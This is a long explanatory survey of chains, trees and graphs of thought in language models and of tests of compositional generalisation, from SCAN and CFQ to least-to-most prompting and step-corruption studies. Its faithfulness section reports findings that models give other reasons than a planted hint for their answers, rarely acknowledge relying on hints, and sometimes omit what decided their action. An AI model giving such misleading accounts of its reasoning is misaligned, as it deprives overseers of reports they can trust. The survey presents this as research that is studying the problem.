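# Chains, trees and graphs of thought in language models, and compositional generalisation

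## Intermediate steps and compositional generalisation

A chain of thought is a sequence of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Writing these steps often improves the answer, especially on arithmetic, logic and other problems that take several steps. The steps can also form a tree, if the model writes several alternative next steps, or a graph, if it combines results from separate branches.

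Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve unseen problems by combining familiar parts in new ways. A person who can work out percentages and convert miles to kilometres can normally solve a problem that needs both, even if they have never seen the two combined. This ability matters for language models because, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, nobody can train a model on every mathematics problem, program or sequence of tool calls it may meet. The model has to reuse what it has learned in combinations that were not in its training, and writing out intermediate steps looks like a natural way to do so.

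### How language models write and learn

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces both one-word answers and forty pages of working. In its basic training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text.

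Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the internal representation of every token, drawing on the tokens before it. The number of layers is fixed, however hard the question. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore models one pass through the network as a circuit of constant depth, so a longer input adds parallel computation but no more sequential steps. This makes a problem hard to solve in one pass when each step needs the result of the previous one. Writing out intermediate steps helps because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which can then build on earlier results. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) treats these written steps as a computational resource and classifies problems by how many of them a transformer needs.

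A prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model. It often includes exemplars, which are solved examples that show the model what to do. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) uses a school arithmetic exemplar in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. A direct-answer exemplar would give only the number 12, without intermediate steps. The chain-of-thought version first works out that Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples and then adds 5 + 7 = 12. Given a new problem after such an exemplar, the model tends to continue in the same style. The exemplar affects only that reply, and the network's weights do not change.

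Further training changes the network itself. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example contains a question, an expert's trace (the full text of the intermediate steps) and a final answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that trace and answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training rewards the ones that succeed. In mathematics and code, a program can check the result, so nobody has to write a worked solution. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a trace with a faulty step still receives the full reward if its final answer is correct.

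A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first to become widely known, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 followed within months. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatically checkable answers as one reason this training became central. Much of the early research on chains, trees and graphs predates o1. The models in those experiments wrote out steps because they were prompted with instructions or worked examples, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model does without such prompts.

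### Thoughts and topologies

*Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have used the word "thought" for a sentence in a line of argument, a partial solution to a number puzzle, a plan for an essay and a list of numbers to sort. It defines a thought as one step in solving a task, which covers all of these uses. A topology is a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of thoughts and E is the set of dependencies between them. An edge runs from thought x to thought y if y depends on x, for instance because y is a revised version of x. x is then called a parent of y, and y a child of x.

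A direct answer is a graph with a single node. In a chain, each thought except the first and last has one parent and one child. In the Game of 24, a common puzzle in this literature, the player must make 24 from four given numbers using ordinary arithmetic. With 14, 8, 8 and 2, a chain might be 14 − 8 = 6, then 6 ÷ 2 = 3, then 3 × 8 = 24.

When the right first step is not clear, a model can try several. Its thoughts then form a tree, in which a thought can have several children but only one parent. From the starting numbers, the model might propose 14 − 8, 8 + 2 and 8 × 8 as separate first steps. An evaluator, which is a model or program that judges how promising a partial solution is, would then score each one, and a search procedure would decide which branch to extend and which to drop.

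Branches can merge in a general graph but not in a tree, where no thought can have more than one parent. Besta and colleagues give the example of sorting a long list by splitting it into shorter lists, sorting each separately, and merging the results. The merged list depends on all the sorted pieces. Splitting a problem into subproblems and using their answers to solve the whole is called decomposition. It doesn't have to produce a branching graph, since the subproblems can form a chain in which each uses the answer to the one before.

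Chains and trees are mathematically special cases of graphs, but Besta and colleagues treat them separately because they perform differently on different tasks. They also distinguish topologies within a single reply from those that span many calls to the model. Topologies that span many calls need a harness, the program around a model that decides what goes into each call and what happens to its output. Their nodes and edges are explicit because someone had to program them. Within a single reply, the nodes and edges are usually implicit. The text is linear, but the seventh sentence may depend only on the second and fifth, so the layout of a trace is an unreliable guide to its topology.

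### New combinations, new instances and longer problems

The idea of compositional generalisation has its roots in the philosophy of language, where the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a toy language that the philosopher Gareth Evans discussed in 1985. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred possible sentences. A speaker who knows the twenty meanings and a rule for joining a name to a predicate would behave identically, on those sentences, to one who had learned all hundred by rote. To tell the two apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker can understand it with the other predicates. Only the speaker who knows the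 rule can, because the other has never memorised those sentences.

Current tests of machine learning systems work in much the same way. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) defined the method precisely in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the basic elements of a problem its atoms and the ways of joining them its compounds. Suppose the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". A suitable test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", since every atom in it is familiar and the compound is new. We could not judge composition from a wrong answer if the question contained an unknown verb, or from a right answer if the compound had already occurred in training.

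Compositional generalisation differs from memorisation, where the model reproduces a stored answer. It is harder to separate from handling a new instance of a familiar pattern. A model that has processed thousands of questions of the form "Who directed X?" can probably answer the same question about a new film by filling the same slot, and few people would count that as much composition. But the smaller the patterns that a test shares with training, the more a new instance resembles a new combination. It therefore seems better to treat the difference as one of degree, and to ask how large the familiar patterns in a given test are. Researchers call test problems in distribution when they resemble the training data, and out of distribution when they differ from it in some stated respect. For compositional generalisation, that respect is how the parts are combined.

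In research on chains of thought, the parts being combined are usually steps of a procedure. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German, and is then asked to translate an English sentence into German. If it writes the French version first, it can use two steps it was trained on. Translating directly would require a mapping for which it had no training examples.

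Length generalisation, a special case of compositional generalisation, means solving instances that need more steps than any in the exemplars or in training. The steps are familiar, but they recur more often. A model could in principle be good at repeating steps for longer and bad at recombining them, or the reverse, though people sometimes use length generalisation as a stand-in for compositional generalisation as a whole, partly because length is easy to vary. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, test the two separately. In some of their experiments, a model trains on short inputs and is then tested on the same task with inputs up to 64 times longer. In others, the subject changes while the shape of the solution stays the same. For example, the model trains on finding texts with a similar writing style and is then tested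 on finding analogous pieces of mathematics.

### The dependency graph of a task

To help explain why some combinations of skills are harder than others, He and colleagues describe each task by its dependency graph, which shows which intermediate results each step needs. Each node stands for one use of a skill. An edge from one node to another means that the second skill takes the output of the first as part of its input. The graph has no loops, and its last node yields the answer.

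One task starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and has three instructions: insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Each instruction applies to the list produced by the previous one, so the dependency graph is a path with three nodes.

He and colleagues sort tasks into three levels, each of which adds a source of difficulty. The simplest tasks repeat a single skill, such as inserting one number after another into a data structure. Only the individual steps can go wrong, but an early mistake spoils everything after it. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100 and errors are independent, fifty steps in a row will all be right only about 60 per cent of the time. Tasks at the next level also switch between skills, as the list example does with insertion and deletion.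 The model must then choose the right operation at each point and put its output into a form that the next operation can use. The hardest tasks also have branches that merge, where the model has to find and combine results that it may have written much earlier. He and colleagues built this scheme to compare training on separate skills with training on whole tasks.

A task's dependency graph can differ in shape from the topology of a particular attempt at solving it. A linear trace can carry out a task with a branching graph if every step comes after the steps it depends on, an arrangement called a topological ordering. A path has only one such ordering, but the sorting task has many because the short lists can be sorted in any order, as long as all of them are sorted before the merge.

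Researchers also have to decide what counts as a skill before they can draw a task's graph. This is far from obvious for a real mathematics problem, so He and colleagues use data structures, where the skills are clear. Researchers who want to know exactly which combinations are new have mostly used artificial tasks, where they write the rules themselves.

### SCAN and the tests that followed

The best known of these is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) created in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test whether the neural networks of the day could recombine what they had learned. The input is a command in very simple English, and the output is a sequence of actions. The commands use four verbs that can take directions ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump"), instructions to turn left or right, and a handful of words that modify or join commands. "Thrice" means that a command is carried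 out three times. "And" joins two commands in the order given, and "after" joins them in reverse order.

In the command "look thrice after jump", "after" means that the right-hand part comes first, so the output starts with JUMP. The left-hand part, "look thrice", gives LOOK LOOK LOOK, so the full output is JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. Each step is easy, but the solver has to apply the rules to the correct parts of the command and combine the results in an order that differs from the order of the words. With 13 words and six actions, the grammar generates 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct output.

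Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time into an internal state and then produce the actions one at a time. The networks had no prior training on language and wrote no intermediate steps. Lake and Baroni tested 180 configurations, which varied in size and design, and ran most of them five times per experiment. The experiments differed in how they split the commands into a training set and a test set.

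In the random split, the networks trained on 80 per cent of the commands, and the best one got 99.8 per cent of the other 20 per cent right. Even with only 4 per cent of the commands in training, one network reached about 93 per cent. The networks did generalise, since none of the test commands had occurred in training, but the test commands were made of large, familiar pieces. Even when training covered 2 per cent of the commands, every command without an "and" or "after" appeared in the training set, alone or as part of a longer command.

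The length split trained networks on the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48. The best network got 20.8 per cent of the test commands right, and nearly all the successes of the configuration that did best overall were on the shortest test sequences. To check whether the networks were stopping too soon, Lake and Baroni forced the output to have the correct length, which raised the best result to 60.2 per cent. Stopping early evidently caused some of the errors, but it leaves many unexplained.

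The "jump" split comes closest to Evans's test. The training set contained every command that used the other verbs, plus the bare command "jump", which was repeated until it made up about a tenth of training presentations. The test used all the longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice". Someone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean should find this trivial, but the best network scored 1.2 per cent.

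The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave about 90 per cent accuracy. The action of turning left also occurs in the output for "walk left" and many other training commands, so those networks had plenty of evidence about how it fits into longer sequences, whereas the jumping action appeared only by itself. Even so, one typical network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which suggests that it had not learned a rule.

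Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked the ability to extract systematic rules from examples. They also acknowledged an obvious objection to their test, that a network trained on "jump" only in isolation has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. So they added longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, accuracy on the rest was 38.3 per cent; with 16 it was 77.8 per cent, and with 32 it was 88.4 per cent. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed many more examples than the rule would require. In a follow-up summarised in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Loula and colleagues objected to the original splits and tried new ones that rearranged familiar words into phrases such as "jump around right". They found considerably more evidence of systematic behaviour but reached the same overall conclusion.

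Explicit rules remove the difficulty. Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a network to propose whole sets of rewriting rules, and a search program checked each proposal against the examples until one fitted. Given enough search, this solved SCAN perfectly. A correct set of rules works for a command of any length, so the length split poses no special problem. Language models later reached similar scores through prompting, with 99.7 per cent on the length split in Zhou and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

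SCAN's language is tiny, and its hand-designed splits test only one or two kinds of novelty. Keysers and colleagues designed CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) to be more realistic and more thorough. It contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, companies and family relations, each paired with the database query that answers it. An algorithm splits the data so that atoms are about equally frequent in training and test, but the distribution of compounds differs as much as possible. It measures this difference by compound divergence, which is one minus the sum over all compounds of p^0.1 × q^0.9, where p is the compound's share of the training set and q its share of the test set. The divergence is 0 if the two sets have identical compounds in identical proportions and 1 if they have none in common. Because the exponent on p is small, whether a compound occurs in training at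 all matters much more than how often it occurs.

Keysers and colleagues tested three types of network, two of them transformers, on CFQ. All three scored above 95 per cent on a random split, but below 20 per cent on average when compound divergence was at its maximum. Across splits, compound divergence explained 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11 to 22 per cent. For these networks, at least, unfamiliar combinations were a bigger obstacle than differences in length.

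*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a benchmark from linguistics, tests whether models can translate English sentences into logical forms when the training data has 21 systematic gaps. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Other gaps involve clauses nested more deeply than any in training. Small networks, including transformers, scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences and 16 to 35 per cent on the gaps. They did worse on new combinations of familiar structures than on familiar words in new positions.

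These scores come from small networks trained on one artificial task, and current language models are quite different. Zhang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, nonetheless regard them as still unreliable at compositional generalisation, even though they can solve some problems that no human can. The claim is also harder to test now. Lake and Baroni knew every command their networks had trained on, but a modern model has trained on a large share of the public internet, where SCAN has been available for years, so nobody can be sure that a given command is new to it. Experimenters therefore tend to define novelty relative to data they control, either the exemplars in the prompt or the data in a further round of training.

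## Chains of thought

To describe a chain of thought formally, call the problem x, the thoughts r₁ to rₙ and the answer a. The model samples r₁ from p(r₁ | x), its probability distribution over first thoughts given the problem. It samples r₂ from p(r₂ | x, r₁), and continues in the same way, so that each thought depends on the problem and on everything written so far. The probability of the whole reply is a product:

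p(r₁, …, rₙ, a | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(a | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

A direct answer comes from p(a | x) alone. Writing thoughts first helps if they make the correct answer more probable than the problem alone does. It can also do harm, because every later step depends on the earlier ones. In the problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples, the correct answer, 12, is easy to predict once the model has written that Anna has 7, but the wrong answer, 8, is just as easy to predict if it has written that Anna has 3.

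### From scratchpads to "Let's think step by step"

The first large language models to write out their working were trained to do so. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on worked solutions, which they called scratchpads. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. The training set had 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Models with a scratchpad could also add some nine- and ten-digit numbers, and larger models did so more reliably. Models trained on the same sums without the steps failed completely on these longer sums.

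Scratchpads also helped with short computer programs. The model predicted a program's output by writing down each line as it would run, with the values of the variables after it, and this raised accuracy on simple artificial programs from 20 to 41.5 per cent. But on programs written by people, with only 374 training problems, the scratchpad version got 5 per cent right and the direct version 10 per cent. The model had to learn the scratchpad format, and Nye and colleagues needed more training data before it helped.

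*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the training with eight worked examples in the prompt. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems used throughout this literature. Accuracy rose from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and from 15.6 to 46.9 per cent for GPT-3. Small models got worse, with a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 falling from 4.0 to 2.4 per cent. Wei and colleagues found that these small models wrote fluent chains that made no sense.

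They also read 50 chains from LaMDA, another Google model, that ended in a correct answer. Nearly all were sound. One exception was a problem in which a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go to eat. The model correctly answered that 12 remain, but only because 12 was the last number it had worked out. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, a little under half were almost right, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

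The wording of the exemplars mattered more on some tasks than on others. Exemplars written by three different people all worked on GSM8K, but on the task of determining whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, accuracy ranged from 71.4 to 99.6 per cent depending on the writer. When Wei and colleagues tried to make a model reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write a chain that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. A low score with chain-of-thought prompting may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

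Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the exemplars too. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the model's response back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to extract the answer. With a later version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Prompts with eight worked exemplars had higher accuracy, at 48.7 and 93.0 per cent. The same sentence worked for sums, coin flips and dates, so the model must already have been able to write useful steps, and a cue was enough to elicit them.

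Some of the reported gains are partly an artefact of the phrase used to extract the baseline's answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, direct answering scored 12.7 per cent with one extraction phrase and 54.3 per cent with another. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 54.8 per cent, so the gain was either 42.1 points or 0.5 points, depending on the baseline's phrase. The arithmetic results don't have this problem, as the direct scores changed by only a few points.

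### Self-consistency

Wei and colleagues had the model always pick the most probable next token. This gives one chain per problem, and a single slip can spoil it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains for each problem instead, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most frequent final answer. They called this self-consistency. Its justification is that many different chains can lead to the same answer, so the total probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

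p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r, a | x)

Here r is a whole chain. There are too many possible chains to compute this sum exactly, but the share of sampled chains that end in a given answer estimates it.

Suppose a model writes seven chains for the apple problem. Three reach 12. Two give 7 because they count only Anna's apples. One treats "2 more" as "2 fewer" and gets 8, and one gives both girls 5 apples and gets 10. The method returns 12, the most common answer, even though most of the chains were wrong. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a model that is right only 30 per cent of the time can still win the vote if its errors are scattered. But if 40 per cent of its chains made the same mistake, the vote would settle on that wrong answer, and extra samples would only make that outcome more certain.

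Wrong answers to arithmetic problems vary enough for voting to help a good deal. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K and from 35.8 to 48.3 per cent on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. UL2, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the chains that the model rated as more probable, but this did no better than counting them equally, because the model gave its correct and incorrect chains nearly the same probability (after adjusting for length).

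Besta and colleagues describe the topology as several parallel paths from a single root. The chains exchange nothing, so they are easy to run in parallel, but a good first half in one chain cannot help another. Voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, so the method suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays.

### Which part of the chain does the work

A chain makes the model produce more tokens, brings relevant knowledge into the text and states intermediate results. Any of these might explain the improvement. Wei and colleagues tried to separate them by changing the exemplars. One version gave only an equation before the answer, another gave a dot for each character in the equation, and a third put the reasoning after the answer, too late to influence it. The table shows LaMDA's percentage accuracy on GSM8K, on the easier word problems in MAWPS, and on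 a task that asks for the last letters of the words in a name ("Amy Brown" gives "yn").

| What the exemplars contain | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Full chain, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

Only the full chain helped on all three. The equation was useful for easy problems, where the model could take it directly from the question. In one harder problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25 per cent more in the next 20. Prompted for an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which it evaluated as 6. With a chain, it first worked out that 25 per cent more than 4 is 5, then added 4 and 5 to get 9. The words seem to have helped it combine the right quantities.

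The result for reasoning after the answer is the most informative of these. Those exemplars contained the same facts and style of argument, so they should have helped too if chains worked merely by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. The result for dots is weaker evidence against the idea that extra computation is what matters, because a row of dots as long as an equation is much shorter than a full chain, and nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots. According to Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, Pfau and colleagues later showed that filler tokens can serve as implicit computation steps, and Goyal and colleagues obtained extra computation from pause tokens that the model learned to use. So it seems that a model can benefit from extra tokens without readable content, but that the models of 2022 did not when merely prompted to produce them.

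*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) tested whether the content of the steps matters by using exemplars whose reasoning was invalid throughout. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) sums up the earlier findings as showing that making the reasoning invalid has little effect on performance. This was unexpected, because the altered exemplars contained little that could help anyone solve the problem, and such a prompt was expected to help little or do worse than one with no reasoning.

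A model can take from an exemplar the kind of steps to write, while drawing the content of those steps from its training. Kojima and colleagues' results support this interpretation, since their prompt contained no reasoning. A model's success at compositional generalisation after a few exemplars is therefore poor evidence that it learned the procedure from them.

### Corrupting a step

Experimenters can test whether a model uses the steps it writes by taking a chain that leads to the right answer, introducing an error into one step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. If the model builds on the error, the step mattered. Three studies from 2026 did this and got rather different results.

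Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of a GSM8K solution containing an arithmetic error. In one problem, the supplied steps gave 42 + 14 as 54 buttons, and GPT-4o-mini took half of 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the steps gave a sum of money as 89 dollars when it should have been 33, and Gemini 3 Flash described the figure as a typo, corrected it and got the right answer. Small models generally followed the error. Accuracy fell from 95 to 39 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and from 96 to 61 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell from 99 to 92 per cent for GPT 5.2 and did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so the differences among the large models mean little, but the gap between large and small models is clear.

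Task difficulty matters as well as model size. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran over 21,000 such tests on Gemma 2 9B, using chains that the model had written itself. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, 22.3 per cent on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, so its answers depended more on the text when the task was harder for it. On easy problems it mostly continued as though the error weren't there, which suggests that it could get the result without the written step.

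Jia and Mu recognised that this comparison was flawed, because they had altered numbers on GSM8K but statements on the other two. They therefore ran the missing combinations. Altered statements misled the model in only 6.5 per cent of cases on GSM8K, while altered numbers did so in 64.5 per cent of cases on the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation that their statistical model explains to the difficulty of the task. I would put less weight on that estimate. Difficulty clearly matters, but so does the kind of error, since altered statements had misled the model in at most about 24 per cent of cases on the same arithmetic problems.

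The two studies also report different results on easy problems. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points on GSM8K in one, while Gemma 2 9B, a model of similar size, hardly ever followed an error on GSM8K in the other. The studies used different models and different kinds of chains. Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied solutions from the dataset, whereas Jia and Mu used the model's own chains on problems it had already solved. A model may recover from an error more easily on a problem it can reliably solve, but neither study isolates the reason for the difference.

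Reasoning models recover better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took the traces of nine such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs and the openings of unrelated chains. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, often after writing something like "Wait, that's not quite right". But the study used only problems that every model had already solved, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that recovery would be less reliable on harder ones.

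Recovery depended mainly on the model that continued the trace. When QwQ-32B took over a disrupted trace from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it usually got the right answer on 97.1 per cent of problems, compared with 65.3 per cent when the small model continued by itself. Recovering from a paragraph of irrelevant text also made the traces between 53 and 665 per cent longer, depending on the model.

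When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far, keeping its content, accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the other changes, and seven of the nine models then wrote shorter traces. The paraphrase had removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Adding "Wait" after a disruption improved accuracy, by as much as 20 points on logic problems when an unrelated chain had been inserted early on. Words that look like padding can evidently affect whether a model checks its work.

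Such tests can easily mislead, as Garcia's experiments show. Many corruption studies give the model a complete chain, including a last line that states the answer. In Garcia's tests on Qwen 2.5 3B, corrupting the final third of such chains lowered accuracy by 76 points. When only the answer line was removed beforehand, the same corruption lowered it by only 4 points. When a chain contained correct reasoning but ended with a wrong answer, models with 7 billion parameters nearly always gave that answer, while a model with 32 billion did so about 1 per cent of the time. Small models, at least, were largely copying the answer. The three studies above mostly avoid this problem by cutting the chain off after the altered step, although some of Jia and Mu's altered statements asserted a wrong answer outright.

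### Whether the chain reflects what produced the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. This is a stronger condition than requiring the answer to depend on the chain's text, because a model might follow every step it writes and still leave out the consideration that decided its answer.

Most tests of faithfulness add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint that one option is correct, and check whether the chain mentions the cue when the answer changes. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often gave other reasons for choosing the hinted answer. Reasoning models do better, but Jia and Mu cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which such models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20 per cent of the time.

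Planted hints are unusual, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for misleading chains on naturally worded factual comparisons and mathematics problems, and describes them as "real, though rare". *Lie to Me* (2026), in its literature review, calls unfaithful chains in natural settings frequent, but the original 2025 paper states explicitly that most chains remain faithful and informative. It recommends using chains to spot unreliable answers, not to certify good ones. Omissions are harder to count than false reasons. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found chains that asserted nothing false but omitted important parts of the decision, so that nobody could have predicted the model's action from reading them.

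### Where chains help

Wei and colleagues suggested that chains help most when a task needs several steps, the model is large, and direct answers improve little as models grow. Their results for PaLM fit the first condition. It scored 94.1 per cent on one-step arithmetic problems with or without a chain, but a chain raised its score on the multi-step problems of MultiArith from 42.2 to 94.7 per cent. Outside mathematics the gains were uneven. PaLM's accuracy rose from 80.5 to 95.4 per cent at judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, but only from 78.1 to 79.9 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. Chains made GPT-3 worse on CommonsenseQA, both with Wei and colleagues' exemplars and with Kojima and colleagues' prompt. When the difficulty lies in knowing a fact, there may be no useful intermediate result to write down.

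Chains of thought also helped PaLM solve problems longer than the examples in its prompt. When the examples used two-word names, it correctly joined the last letters of four-word names 63 per cent of the time, compared with a nearly perfect score on two-word names. Direct prompting failed on the four-word names.

Chains of thought now work in smaller models than they did in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to developers fine-tuning models to write chains. In Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma 2 9B solved 86.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems it was given. PaLM, with about sixty times as many parameters, had solved 56.9 per cent.

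That training has also changed what a step-by-step prompt can add. In one test, Aravindan and Kejriwal removed the later steps of a solution and ended the text with "Therefore, the answer is:", a cue to answer directly. Ministral 3B, a small model, lost 15 points and in one case guessed. Ministral 8B lost 10 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 3, but none of the other ten models lost more than a point. In the example they give, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps anyway. A current model that does this gains little from being told to think step by step, and comparing its scores with and without the instruction would not measure what the steps contribute. To measure that, an experimenter has to make sure the model answers without writing them.

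## Breaking a problem into ordered subproblems

Chain-of-thought prompting with 2022 models lost accuracy quickly when a problem needed more steps than the examples in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting for such problems. The model first lists easier subproblems, then solves them in order and can use each answer in solving the later ones.

### How least-to-most prompting works

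The method uses two prompts. The first contains examples of problems broken into subproblems, followed by the new problem, and the model replies with a list of subproblems. The second contains examples of solved subproblems, followed by the first subproblem on that list. A program appends the model's answer and the next subproblem to the second prompt, then calls the model again. The original problem comes last on the list, so the last reply contains the final answer.

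Take the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk". "Look right" means turning right and then looking, "around" means doing this four times to complete a circle, and "thrice" repeats the whole circle three times. The first prompt leads the model to split the command at "and" and then to build up the left-hand part gradually. The second stage takes five calls:

1. "Look right" gives TURN_RIGHT LOOK.
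2. "Look around right" repeats that result four times.
3. "Look around right thrice" repeats the result of step 2 three times, which makes twelve turns and twelve looks.
4. "Walk" gives WALK.
5. The full command joins the results of steps 3 and 4, for 25 actions in all.

Each call adds one operation to something the model has already worked out. This command is one of the exemplars in the first prompt, but the model handled unseen commands the same way. Given "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right", it wrote a list of the same kind and produced the correct 27 actions. To save space, Zhou and colleagues had it write repetitions as multiplications, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded them afterwards. The model therefore never had to write out a long sequence or keep count while doing so.

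### Longer lists of words

The benefit is clearest on the last-letter task. The first exemplar in the least-to-most prompt works through "think, machine", which gives "ke". The second extends the list to "think, machine, learning" and adds "g" to the earlier answer. Together, they show a starting case and how to extend it. The chain-of-thought prompt uses the same two lists but works out the second from scratch. Zhou and colleagues tested both prompts on 500 lists of each length with code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained on code. They also tested chain-of-thought prompts with more exemplars, to check whether the shorter prompt had put the method at a disadvantage. The table shows percentage accuracy.

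| Words in the list | Chain, 2 exemplars | Chain, 8 exemplars | Least-to-most, 2 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 56.8 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 46.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 74.0 |

Direct prompting scored zero at every length. Between four and twelve words, each extra word reduced the remaining accuracy by about 11 per cent for chain-of-thought prompting with two exemplars and by about 3 per cent for least-to-most prompting.

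The mistakes made with chain-of-thought prompting suggest why it does worse than least-to-most prompting at joining the last letters of a list of words. In all five failed chains that Zhou and colleagues print, the model identified every last letter correctly but joined them wrongly, for instance turning t, e, y, s, y, s into "teyssy". A chain has to join up to twelve letters at once, while least-to-most prompting adds one at a time. Joining was still the main source of error with least-to-most prompting, where 19 of the 20 failures they examined on twelve-word lists involved a dropped or added letter.

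### SCAN with 22 exemplars

For SCAN, Zhou and colleagues wrote 8 exemplars of splitting commands and 14 of mapping commands to actions. On the length split, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7 per cent. A chain-of-thought prompt with the same 14 mapping exemplars scored 16.2 per cent, slightly below the 16.7 per cent for direct answers. Two weaker models both scored 0 with chain-of-thought prompting, and 76.0 and 60.7 per cent with least-to-most prompting.

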